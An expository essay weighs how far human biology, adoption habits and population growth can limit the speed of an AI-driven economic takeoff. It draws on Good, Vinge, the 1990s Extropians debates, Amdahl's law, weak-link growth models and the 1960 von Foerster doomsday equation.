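# How far human biology and habits limit the speed of a technological takeoff

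## What would be limited, and where the question comes from

A technological takeoff is a shift from today's rates of economic and technical growth to much higher ones, driven by machines that do what people do now. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. Some forecasters think machines able to do most human work would raise that rate to 30% or more, which is usually called explosive growth. A few expect changes as large as the industrial revolution to happen within months or days.

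A common objection to the idea of a fast takeoff is that people are slow. A child takes close to two decades to become a worker. People today have much the same eyes, ears and brains as their great-grandparents, and take in words at about the same speed. Households, firms and governments need years to take up a new tool even when it plainly works, and sometimes they refuse it. If a takeoff has to pass through any of these processes, it can go no faster than they do, but whether it has to is less obvious than the objection implies.

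### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity is the proportion by which it grows per year. Rates here are continuous unless stated otherwise, so growth compounds at every instant rather than once a year. A quantity that starts at x₀ and grows at a constant rate g equals x₀e^(gt) after t years. It doubles when gt equals ln 2, about 0.69, so its doubling time is about 0.69/g years.

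| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 1.1 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.35 |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 20 |
| 100% | 0.69 years (about 8 months) | 22,000 |

Continuous and ordinary year-on-year growth rates are nearly equal when growth is slow, but the gap between them widens as growth speeds up. A continuous rate of 100% multiplies a quantity by 2.72 in a year, while a year-on-year rate of 100% doubles it.

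Growth at a constant rate is exponential, even at 1% a year, although in everyday speech "exponential" just means fast. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity rises. In the simplest version the rate is proportional to the quantity, so that dx/dt = kx². If something that follows this rule grows at 3% a year now, its growth rate will have doubled by the time its size has doubled, and the next doubling will take half as long. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8, and the next about 4. The infinite series of doublings adds up to only 33 years, at which point the formula reaches infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The growth rate passes 30% only a little over three years before the singularity, and 100% one year before it. World population followed a curve of roughly this kind for a long time, as a well-known equation of 1960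 described.

Even weak feedback leads to a singularity. If the growth rate is proportional to x raised to some power ε, the time left before the singularity is 1/(εg), where g is today's growth rate. With ε = 1 and growth of 3%, that gives the 33 years above. With ε = 0.1, where doubling x raises its growth rate by only 7%, it gives 333 years. The singularity disappears only when ε = 0, which is plain exponential growth. Sandberg (2009) reviewed the published models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and likewise concluded that even small increasing returns (where doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output) tend to produce radical growth.

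No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth must depart from the formula before the date when the formula gives an infinite value. Human limits might stop growth near the start, while physical limits might leave room for an enormous amount of it first.

### The case for a very fast change

The classic argument for a runaway comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966; some references give 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and that people would not need to invent anything else after the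 first ultraintelligent machine.

Good's loop covers only design. No humans take part after the first machine, so the argument seems immune to human slowness. But the loop doesn't specify how long each step takes, and it omits what must happen before a better design can change the world, such as building it, paying for it and getting people to use it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the transition would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. When he asked what the world would look like afterwards, he meant after "a month or two (or a day or two)".

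The support for this speed is an analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because they can test a change only by living or dying with it. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still would open a gap as large as the one between humans and other animals. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how much progress speeds up when thinking does.

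Vinge also made a passing concession to the other side, writing that without superhuman minds, progress would yield a glut of technical riches "never properly absorbed". Vinge thus assumed that ordinary people can absorb only so much, and escaped the limit by supposing that superhuman minds would absorb the rest. In another passage, which gives an idea of what happens if they don't, Vinge imagined a mind whose human keepers think a million times more slowly than it does. To that mind, waiting one minute for a person's answer would feel like nearly two years.

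### How the human objection arose

Early versions of the objection appeared on the Extropians list, a 1990s email forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human life. In August 1997 Anders Sandberg, then a regular on the list and later a researcher at Oxford, asked how well people adapt to change, whether culture could make them more flexible, and whether companies could adapt fast enough in the years before a singularity. In scenarios he had been working on with a group called Aleph, a badly adapted society could slow technology down, but if it tried to control a new technology and failed, a very fast transition could follow, probably with social upheaval. Sandberg admitted that the scenarios might not reflect reality, but they raise the possibility that slow human adaptation would only delay changes, which would then happen all at once.

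Dan Clemmensen, another member, replied the same day. In *Smoothing the Path*, Clemmensen (1997) judged companies vulnerable to rapid change, the financial system more so, and most individuals most vulnerable of all. Clemmensen gave a personal example, writing that anyone in the same job with only the skills of ten years earlier would be unemployable.

The list returned to limits in October, though mostly to limits of a different kind. Naam (1997), in *Constraints on the "singularity"*, pointed out that a curve of computing power may seem to shoot up to infinity, but constraints on the processes behind it will flatten it. These included the speed of light, the smallest size at which anyone can build, and the difficulty of predicting complex structures. A day later Naam added a constraint closer to human work, the need for new theory. Technology advances quickly until it reaches the edge of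 what current theory explains, then slows until someone produces a better theory. Theory is therefore a bottleneck, a necessary step whose slowness limits the speed of the whole process.

On 13 October 1997 Sandberg answered Naam and announced "a small essay about the limitations of the singularity idea". Sandberg's website lists the essay as "The Limitations of the Singularity" on the Transhuman Page's index, *The Singularity*. In the post, Sandberg argues from physics and mentions no human limit. Under the Bekenstein bound, a sphere of a given size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so no technology curve can become truly vertical.

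In a second post that day, Sandberg wrote that if the pace of development stayed constant, progress would follow an S-curve, slowing as gradually as it had risen. If progress kept speeding itself up, as Vinge supposed, it would accelerate until it reached the limit and then flatten abruptly. In that case, accelerating growth is poor evidence that no limit lies ahead, and the same would hold for a human limit that takes effect only at high speed.

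### The 1998 discussion

The human objection received its most thorough early discussion a year later, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to write comments on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each. An open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

The philosopher Max More made the case most directly. He readily accepted that machines could reach human-level intelligence and that progress would then speed up impressively, but he doubted that everything would change within days or weeks. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence that wanted to alter the world would need money and the cooperation of others, and would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Above all, it would have to work mostly at the pace of companies and other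 organisations that were slower but still dominant. His evidence was the office computer, which businesses used for decades before clear gains in productivity appeared, because firms first had to rebuild their ways of working around it.

This argument is strong as long as its premise holds. The office computer was a tool used by human organisations, so its history shows how fast such organisations change. It is much weaker evidence about a world in which machines run their own organisations. More partly conceded this by saying that physical change would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology (manufacturing atom by atom) arrived before the superintelligence did.

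In his own comment, Hanson foresaw spurts of economic growth from "eliminating today's biological bounds on reproduction rates" once human minds could run as software. He treated biology as a real but removable limit on growth. But he rejected the step from faster thinking to ever-faster growth. If a quicker mind makes certain calculations cheaper, world output jumps once, but that alone does not make it grow faster in later years. Designers also make the easy improvements first, so further improvements may get harder as fast as the designers get smarter.

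*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), a paper from the same summer, identified impatience as another human limit. People want a reward for putting off consumption, and economists call the size of that reward the discount rate. Hanson argued that human discount rates limit the rate of return on investment in the familiar slow mode of growth, but that in a possible fast mode the world's wealth would limit investment. He thought historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half.

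Sandberg's comment came closest to listing the limits. New products must earn enough to pay for their development, which is hard if very few people can afford them. Even advanced factories need time for redesign and testing. Human adaptability is limited. People also need knowledge, which Sandberg thought especially important. As total knowledge grows, each person masters a smaller share of it, so projects need more specialists, and a group must be above some minimum size to keep developing technology indefinitely. Sandberg guessed that this minimum lay between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. This limit mainly restrains a small group trying to leave everyone else behind, and has little effect on the speed of the world as a whole.

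### Vinge's reply

Vinge still thought the transition would probably be "superfast", although he believed a slow one would be far safer and hoped for it. In response to the worry that adoption would be slow, he predicted that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that "adoption will be forced", even where owners had sunk huge sums into the old ones. Gregory Benford expected friction and outraged outsiders to get in the way. Vinge answered that superhuman beings would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people left behind.

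That last answer is central to the dispute with More. Our pace matters to the machines if they must trade with us, get our permission or hire us, but it may hardly matter if they can build a separate economy. Neither side in 1998 had evidence on which would happen. Vinge suggested some good signs to watch for. The most effective research groups would no longer be short of scientists and engineers, and lasting technological unemployment would appear. Both would mean that human labour was ceasing to be the scarce input.

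Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, read Vinge's analogy as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and raised two objections. Growth had risen enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and it had barely responded when computer processors became vastly faster during the twentieth century.

In a discussion of this on the list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney suggested that there had so far been too little computing power to make a difference, and that ideas might one day leave the laboratories much faster than society could take them in. Hanson replied that the rate at which people can absorb changes "has long been a limiting factor". He allowed that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at their current pace, output might double every two years, but he doubted that this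 was fast enough for Vinge. A doubling time of two years is a growth rate of about 35%. By the definition above, Hanson's sceptical figure already counts as explosive growth, and much of the disagreement was over whether to expect far faster growth than that.

In the same debate, Vinge sorted the possible futures into no singularity, a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, later described a soft takeoff as one that takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. He described a hard takeoff as one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. In 1998 he had ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage very complex software.

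The human objection is much stronger against the faster of these two speeds. A single unavoidable step that takes a person a week is enough to rule out a takeoff of 100 hours. A takeoff that lasts ten years leaves time for a lot of reading, arguing and buying, though not for raising a new generation of workers. People also need not all move at the same speed. In a 2008 interview, republished as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge imagined that one segment of society might absorb immense changes and move away from the rest.

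### Questions to ask of any claimed limit

Participants in the 1998 discussion often misunderstood one another because "people are slow" can mean several things. Five questions help clarify what a particular limit would do.

1. What quantity does it bound? Biology bounds the rate at which a population grows. The senses bound a flow, so many bits per second for each person. Habit often imposes a waiting time. A bound on one of these is not yet a bound on the growth of output.

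2. Does the process need the human step? Good's machine designers needed no people at all, while More's superintelligence needed them at every turn.

3. How fast can the step run when people try hard? The usual pace may reflect cost or lack of interest. What matters is the rate limit, the highest speed the step can reach however much anyone spends on it.

4. What could replace the step or speed it up? Hanson's software minds would remove the biological bound on reproduction without any change in human biology.

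5. Does the limit cap growth or delay it? A cap holds growth down for as long as it lasts, and a delay only postpones it. Suppose that machines could lift growth from 3% to 30% a year. If a human limit caps growth at 3% for thirty years, output ends up about 2.5 times as large as it began. If the limit delays the change by ten years and then gives way, output over the same thirty years grows about 545-fold.

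## Deciding whether a slow human step holds back the whole

Suppose a job takes ten days. Machines can do nine days of the work, and a person must do the rest. Even if the machines become so fast that their part takes no time, the job still takes a day, so it can run at most ten times faster than before. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, whose 1967 paper dealt with how far extra processors can speed up a calculation. If machines do a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

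1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.9, machines that are ten times faster speed up the job 5.3 times, and machines that are a hundred times faster speed it up 9.2 times. Even machines that are a million times faster speed it up just under 10 times.

Once machines are fast, the human share of the work matters much more than any further gain in machine speed. If people do half of the work, the whole process can become at most 2 times as fast, compared with 1,000 times if they do a thousandth of it. Even if a human will always be involved, predicting the speed therefore requires an estimate of how much of the time the human takes.

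Whether a slow step delays the whole also depends on which steps must wait for it. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, traces Amdahl's law to the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. One processor needs about a thousand steps to add up a thousand numbers, but a thousand processors need only about ten rounds, because they can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Calculating the paths of three bodies moving under each other's gravity can't be split up this way, since each moment depends on the one before. Similarly, a lawyer's week of reading a contract delays nothing if builders can put up the factory in the meantime, but it adds a week if they have to wait for the lawyer's signature.

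### The same law for a whole economy

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can replace the human step. Economists relax that assumption with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If human work becomes 1% more expensive relative to machine work, the ratio of human to machine work that buyers use falls by about σ%. At σ = 0 the two are used in fixed proportions, and at very high values they are interchangeable.

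A production function is a formula for output in terms of inputs. The usual one for this purpose keeps σ constant. With machine work M, human work H and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is

Y = (0.9M^ρ + 0.1H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1/2, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.9/M + 0.1/H)

M and H both start at 1, so output does too. If H stays at 1, this is Amdahl's formula with M in place of s. As M grows without limit, 0.9/M approaches zero and Y approaches 10H, so output eventually grows only as fast as H. The table shows output over time when machine work grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year and human work doesn't grow.

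| Year | Machine work | Output | Growth rate of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 77% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 55% |
| 3 | 20 | 6.9 | 31% |
| 5 | 148 | 9.4 | 6% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 10.0 | 0.04% |

Growth falls because the growth rate of output is an average of the growth rates of the two inputs, weighted by their shares of total cost. Machines start with 90% of the cost, but by the time M reaches 81 they account for only 10%, because machine work has become so cheap. Near the ceiling, an extra unit of human work adds a hundred times as much output as it did at the start, so anyone who finds a substitute for it stands to earn a great deal.

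The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With the same weights, it is 2.7 times the starting output at σ = 0.3, 10 times at σ = 0.5 and 1,000 times at σ = 0.75. At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears, and output's growth rate is 0.9 times the growth rate of M plus 0.1 times that of H. Above 1, production no longer requires people. At σ = 2, an economy with no human work would produce 0.81M, so losing the people would reduce its initial output by about a fifth and would not slow its later growth.

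To test a claimed human limit, we therefore also need to estimate the human step's share of time or cost, and how fast that share is shrinking. Most of the disagreement among economists is about that rate.

### Weak links

Economists call a task a weak link if production needs it and more of other things can't make up for a shortage of it. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. In their model, machines take over more and more of the tasks involved in making goods and finding new ideas, but the tasks left to people can hold growth down. Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in their summary of the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that growth can still explode if machines take over every task of both kinds.

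Jones and Tonetti then quantify the argument. In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task, and a firm automates the task once machines are cheaper. Different tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3.

Two kinds of evidence support so low a figure. First, recent estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the capital–labour figure also reflects firms moving tasks from people to machines. Second, the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now carries about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. An input's share of income falls in this way when it becomes plentiful but the things it must be used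 with do not.

By the same model, if no more tasks had been automated after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, American business would have missed 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. If the model is right, most of that growth came from automating more tasks, and much less came from improving machines at tasks already automated.

The formula gives small gains from even extreme automation of a fixed list of tasks. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% at σ = 1/2, and by less at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of the economy, and infinitely productive machines for all of it would raise output by 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from a later article by Jones, in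 which replacing half of all inputs raises output by 19%, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures in which machines take over more tasks as new ideas improve them. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. In a newer run, reported in slides for Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fast case. Jones concludes there that growth could explode, but slowly.

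In the fast case, the weak links delay the singularity by roughly 17 years. The earlier formula for the time left before a singularity, 1/(εg), gives about 23 years with this model's feedback and its starting growth of 4.2%, while the full simulation takes about 40. Jones and Tonetti call the simple calculation only a rough approximation.

These results depend on some rough estimates. Jones and Tonetti measured automation by having ChatGPT's Deep Research list tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one at various dates. Their lower bound for how much faster machines improve than people is 3.6 percentage points a year for American business, but it drops to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate.

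### How fast the human list would have to shrink

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will progress. Much of that disagreement is about weak links, and critics have several replies to the weak-link argument.

Most importantly, the list of human tasks can shrink, which raises the ceiling, and the ceiling disappears if the list empties. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* contains the algebra for working out how fast the list must shrink to allow a given rate of growth. If workers move into whatever tasks remain, and people are about equally good at all of them, the ceiling's growth rate equals the rate at which the list shrinks divided by (1 − σ), plus any growth from better or more numerous workers. At σ = 0.3, a ceiling that rises by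 30% a year requires the list to shrink by about 21% a year, or to halve every 3.3 years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, which means the list shrank by about 1.7% a year, halving roughly every forty years. Even their fast case starts at only 4% a year. Explosive growth under this ceiling would require automation to spread about twelve times faster than it has since 1950.

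Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at every task that growth needs. The blogger argues that earlier machines each did one job, so each new task needed a new invention, whereas learning in current AI carries over from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest and would barely show such a change. On this view, σ stops mattering once humans are no longer the weak links, and shortages of things like energy limit growth instead. The argument is weakest on physical work, where the blogger extends a trend in cognitive tests to robots and expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by the end of the decade.

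There is also an economic reason to expect the list to shrink faster once it starts to hold back output. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves work of all kinds. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that inventors would target the bottlenecks, because removing those would earn them the most. Coey adds that the model has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a similar effect with data. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, owners put more of their capital into the tasks for which they have the least data. Machines then improve at those tasks, and in the model automation eventually covers all of them. Poor substitutability makes weak links a serious constraint, but it also draws effort towards them, at least where the machines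 need more data.

Other models reach conflicting conclusions. Davidson and colleagues (2026) find that a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough, according to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research. If the share of that research that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, people become the limiting factor, even if machines improve rapidly at everything else. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) concludes that human labour will have a lasting role, but it assumes that no amount of computing can automate some physical tasks, which is the point in dispute.

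Another reply is that people can move to the tasks machines haven't taken over. The worked example above kept H at 1, which assumes that people who lose their jobs to machines never take other work. Suppose instead that people start out spread evenly over all the tasks, and machines then take over nine-tenths of those tasks. If everyone moves into the remaining tenth, each remaining task gets ten times as much human work. H rises to 10, and the ceiling of 10H rises from 10 to 100. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling rises from 2.7 to 27.

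This also changes the static results. The 18% gain from automating all cognitive work is calculated with the displaced workers idle. If they moved into the remaining human tasks, doubling the workforce there, and did the work as well as the people already doing it, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Most accountants would need training before they could rewire a house, so the larger figure describes an economy that has had time to retrain its workers.

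Finally, the ceiling may be high enough that reaching it would count as a takeoff. At 3% growth a year, output takes 77 years to rise tenfold. At 30%, which is explosive by the usual definition, it takes under eight. In the table above, growth stays above 30% for three years even though people never get faster. A ceiling of ten therefore allows a few years of explosive growth, but not decades. At σ = 0.3 and with nobody changing jobs, the ceiling is only 2.7, and an economy growing at 30% would reach it in a little over three years.

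### When machines and people work at different speeds

The people who run a process can redesign it, though the formulas treat the human step as a fixed part of it. Sandberg points out that the slowest participant sets the pace of any interaction. Fast systems therefore have a reason to deal mostly with each other and limit their contact with humans. Engineers already design systems to send slow components as few requests as possible, and organisations sideline people who are slow to respond.

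Share trading is Sandberg's clearest example of firms removing a slow human step. Around 2000, automated trades took about a second. By 2010 the delay was down to milliseconds, and by some estimates a one-millisecond advantage was worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. No human trader can compete at that speed, so people no longer decide on individual trades in much of the market.

Sandberg distinguishes two gaps that appear when this happens. A cybernetic gap is a difference in speed between a process and whatever is meant to control it. An ethical gap is a difference in speed between the machines and the human world, which makes it hard for people to set the machines' goals. Stock exchanges handle the cybernetic gap with circuit breakers, rules that automatically stop trading when prices or volumes move in specified ways. These work at machine speed, but they catch only the kinds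 of trouble their designers foresaw. Governments can also order machines to slow down, for example by imposing delays on trades.

The pressure on a slow human step can be strong, as it is for drone pilots. As the aircraft and its systems get faster, the pilot becomes the slowest part and limits performance the most. But morally responsible decisions take time, and the pilot is blamed for both poor performance and questionable actions.

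Sandberg's paper is conceptual, and its best example, share trading, is an easy case. A trade consists almost entirely of information, so a firm can remove the human without moving anything physical. A hospital or a building site would be harder to rearrange. Still, the argument undermines the assumption that a human step will stay on the critical path because it is there now. As the machines get faster, a firm loses more by keeping that step.

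### Thorstad's bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the same arithmetic to argue against a runaway in machine intelligence. A program consists of many processes, he argues, and if nine-tenths of them speed up and the rest can't, it runs only ten times faster. Strictly, this holds if the nine-tenths is a share of running time, not of the number of processes. Better hardware also depends on mines, factories and power supplies, which people can speed up, but hardly by a factor of thousands overnight. A fast and lasting runaway would have to overcome every major bottleneck of this kind.

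The argument works well against the claim Thorstad is attacking, that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Advocates of that claim often have a factor of 100 or 1,000 in mind. If speed is a fair stand-in for intelligence here, a thousandfold gain is possible only if less than 0.1% of the total cannot be sped up. Explosive economic growth requires a much smaller gain, so a bottleneck that rules out the thousandfold gain could still allow a decade of explosive growth.

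Few of Thorstad's bottlenecks are human. Most are physical or computational, so they would remain even if machines did all the work. Thorstad first concludes that bottlenecks would slow or delay self-improvement, but the summary that follows makes the much stronger claim that a single bottleneck is enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. Some bottlenecks only cause a delay, such as the years it may take to build a power station.

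### Three ways to misjudge a human limit

Thorstad's summary treats a delay as a cap, though Jones's own abstract describes the weak links as something "which delays the large gains". The same mistake is easy to make with human limits, because early evidence is often consistent with both. Jones and Tonetti ran their slower simulation with every task eventually automated, with 3% of tasks never automated, and with a human share that shrinks but never quite reaches zero. In the first case, growth eventually explodes. In the second, it falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which they set at 0.5% a year. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so someone living through that period could not tell from growth figures whether people were capping growth or only delaying it.

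Another mistake is to assume that today's list of tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still be helping confused dementia patients through the night, running kindergarten classes and rewiring old buildings for several decades. These are reasonable guesses about those jobs as people now do them. But a task can leave the list even if no machine ever does it the way people do. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with tractors that steer by satellite.

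Enthusiasts also get the list wrong, usually by mistaking one task for the whole job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their work.

It is also easy to confuse steps that people must do with steps that people prefer other people to do. Jones and Tonetti list professional sport among the tasks that may stay human. A robot that outran every athlete would not change that, since the audience pays to watch humans. But keeping sport human would not slow chip production, which does not depend on it. Bayesian Investor accepts that sport and dementia care may stay human, and denies that growth depends on them.

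A preference for services provided by humans can still slow measured growth. If people spend most of their rising incomes on human company, human teaching and live performance, those services take up a growing share of the economy, and they can't expand much faster than the number of people who provide them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It could slow the growth of total consumption without slowing the machines that design chips, build power stations or make weapons.

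## How fast a human population can grow

If production needs human work that nothing can replace, output eventually grows only as fast as the supply of that work. People can increase the supply by becoming more skilled or more numerous. Biology limits how fast the population can grow, and that limit is fairly easy to calculate.

The calculation needs two numbers. The net reproduction rate, R, is the average number of daughters a newborn girl will bear, allowing for deaths. The length of a generation, T, is the average age at which mothers have their daughters. Each generation of women is R times as large as the one born T years earlier. A population growing at a continuous rate r multiplies by e^(rT) over the same period, so e^(rT) = R, and

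r = (ln R)/T

Suppose every woman has 15 children, all of them survive, and a generation lasts 27 years. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 15 births include about 7.3 daughters. The natural logarithm of 7.3 is 1.99, and dividing it by 27 gives growth of about 7.4% a year, a doubling in a little over nine years. This method slightly understates the rate, because a mother's early daughters start their own families sooner and so add more to growth than her late ones. If mothers spread their births evenly between the ages of 16 and 38, an exact calculation gives about 7.8%.

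No known population has come close to 15 births per woman, so this ceiling is generous. Doubling births to 30 per woman would raise growth only to 9.9% a year, because growth depends on the logarithm of R. A population would need about 3,300 surviving daughters per woman to grow by 30% a year, the rate that counts as explosive for output.

The Hutterites, a religious community of farmers in North America, are the usual example of very high fertility. In the mid-twentieth century their married women had about ten children each, and the community grew by about 4% a year. The world's population has never grown nearly so fast. Our World in Data puts the peak at 2.3% in 1963, while *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, a review of population models, puts it at about 2.1% in 1962. For 2026, Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) gives a population of 8.30 billion and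 a growth rate of 0.83%, using United Nations projections.

| Population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme case (15 births, all surviving) | 7.4% | 9 years |
| Hutterites, mid-twentieth century | about 4% | 17 years |
| World at its peak, early 1960s | 2.1–2.3% | 30–33 years |
| World, 2026 | 0.83% | 84 years |

Fertility has fallen further than these growth rates suggest. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the newest edition as of autumn 2026, puts it at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The replacement level, at which each generation just replaces the one before, is about 2.1. By the formula, 2.25 births would sustain growth of only about 0.25% a year. The actual rate is more than three times that because past growth left the world with many young adults, who together have many children even when each couple has few. Demographers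 call this momentum, and the UN expects it to account for 79% of population growth up to 2054.

A newborn also takes about twenty years to become a worker. A baby boom that began now would add almost nobody to the workforce before the mid-2040s, and until then raising the children would take adults away from other work. In a population that had been growing at 7.4% a year for a long time, about 78% of people would be under 20. An economy growing by 30% a year would expand about 400-fold while the first of the extra babies grew up. Higher birth rates therefore can't contribute to a takeoff that lasts a decade.

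### An equation that reached infinity in 2026

A population forecast can exceed the biological limit on growth without anyone noticing if it extends a curve of total numbers and never mentions births. A famous example is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*. *Doomsday* fitted an equation to world population that gives an infinite population on 13 November 2026.

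In the usual biological model, a population grows more slowly as it gets larger and eventually levels off, as fruit flies in a milk bottle do because they compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues began by arguing that people can escape this pattern because they communicate. This lets them form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may protect its members better and give them better living conditions, so the growth rate should rise with the population.

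To express this, they made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a number to be estimated. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date, K is a constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that looked copied from one another. The best fit had K at 179 billion, k at 0.990 and t₀ at 2026.87, with a margin of 5.5 years on the date. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Since k is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. The exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

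The stability of the predicted date reassured the authors. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They extrapolated only 4% beyond their last data point. They expected technology to keep everyone fed, but wrote of their great-great-grandchildren, "They will be squeezed to death." According to TIME (1960), von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to draw attention to the need for birth control. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population constant by cutting the average family to just over two children.

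The figure of 4% is misleading, though. It measures calendar time from the year 0, and the thing being extrapolated was a growth rate. The equation's growth rate is

0.99/(2026.87 − t)

The equation's growth rate is 1.4% in 1958 and roughly doubles each time the years left before the population becomes infinite halve. Extending the curve by 4% in time therefore raises the growth rate from 1.4% without limit. The rate passes the lower estimate of the real peak, 2.1%, in about 1980 and the higher estimate, 2.3%, in about 1984. It passes the Hutterites' 4% in 2002 and the extreme case of 7.4% in 2013. By mid-2025 the population would have had to double in less time than a pregnancy takes.

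This would not have been hard to work out in 1960, but the equation doesn't account for how fast women can have children, so its good fit to past totals didn't reveal the problem. Other forecasts of hyperbolic growth can be checked the same way, by converting the curve into a growth rate for each year and comparing that with the fastest rate the underlying process allows.

The equation did well for a long time. In 1963, when real growth peaked above 2%, the equation gave only 1.55%, so the population was growing faster than predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists follow-up articles including "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the equation's forecasts during the 1970s and 1980s were closer than those of many demographers, and that the population did not fall below the curve until about 1993.

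By then the growth rate had been falling for thirty years. Population totals continued to match the equation long after its central assumption, that growth speeds up as numbers rise, had stopped being true. Growth rates start to fall before totals do, so the rate is a better early sign that an acceleration is ending. After 1993 the gap between the equation and the actual population widened quickly. The equation gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion. The equation's doomsday passed last month with the population at about 8.3 billion.

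Later work has also narrowed the period over which the equation holds. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, analysed growth rates directly instead of fitting a curve to population totals. They found that the 1960 equation describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well, but that the pattern has reversed over the past six decades. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, likewise finds fast hyperbolic growth only after about 1700, and attributes the change to fossil fuels. The original paper found agreement over two thousand years partly because it used few early estimates, and those were rough.

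### Adding a human lifetime to the formula

In the 1990s the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza tried to repair the equation by putting a human timescale into it. He rounded k to 1, so that the population is C/(t₀ − t), where C is a constant. The number of people added each year is then

dN/dt = C/(t₀ − t)²

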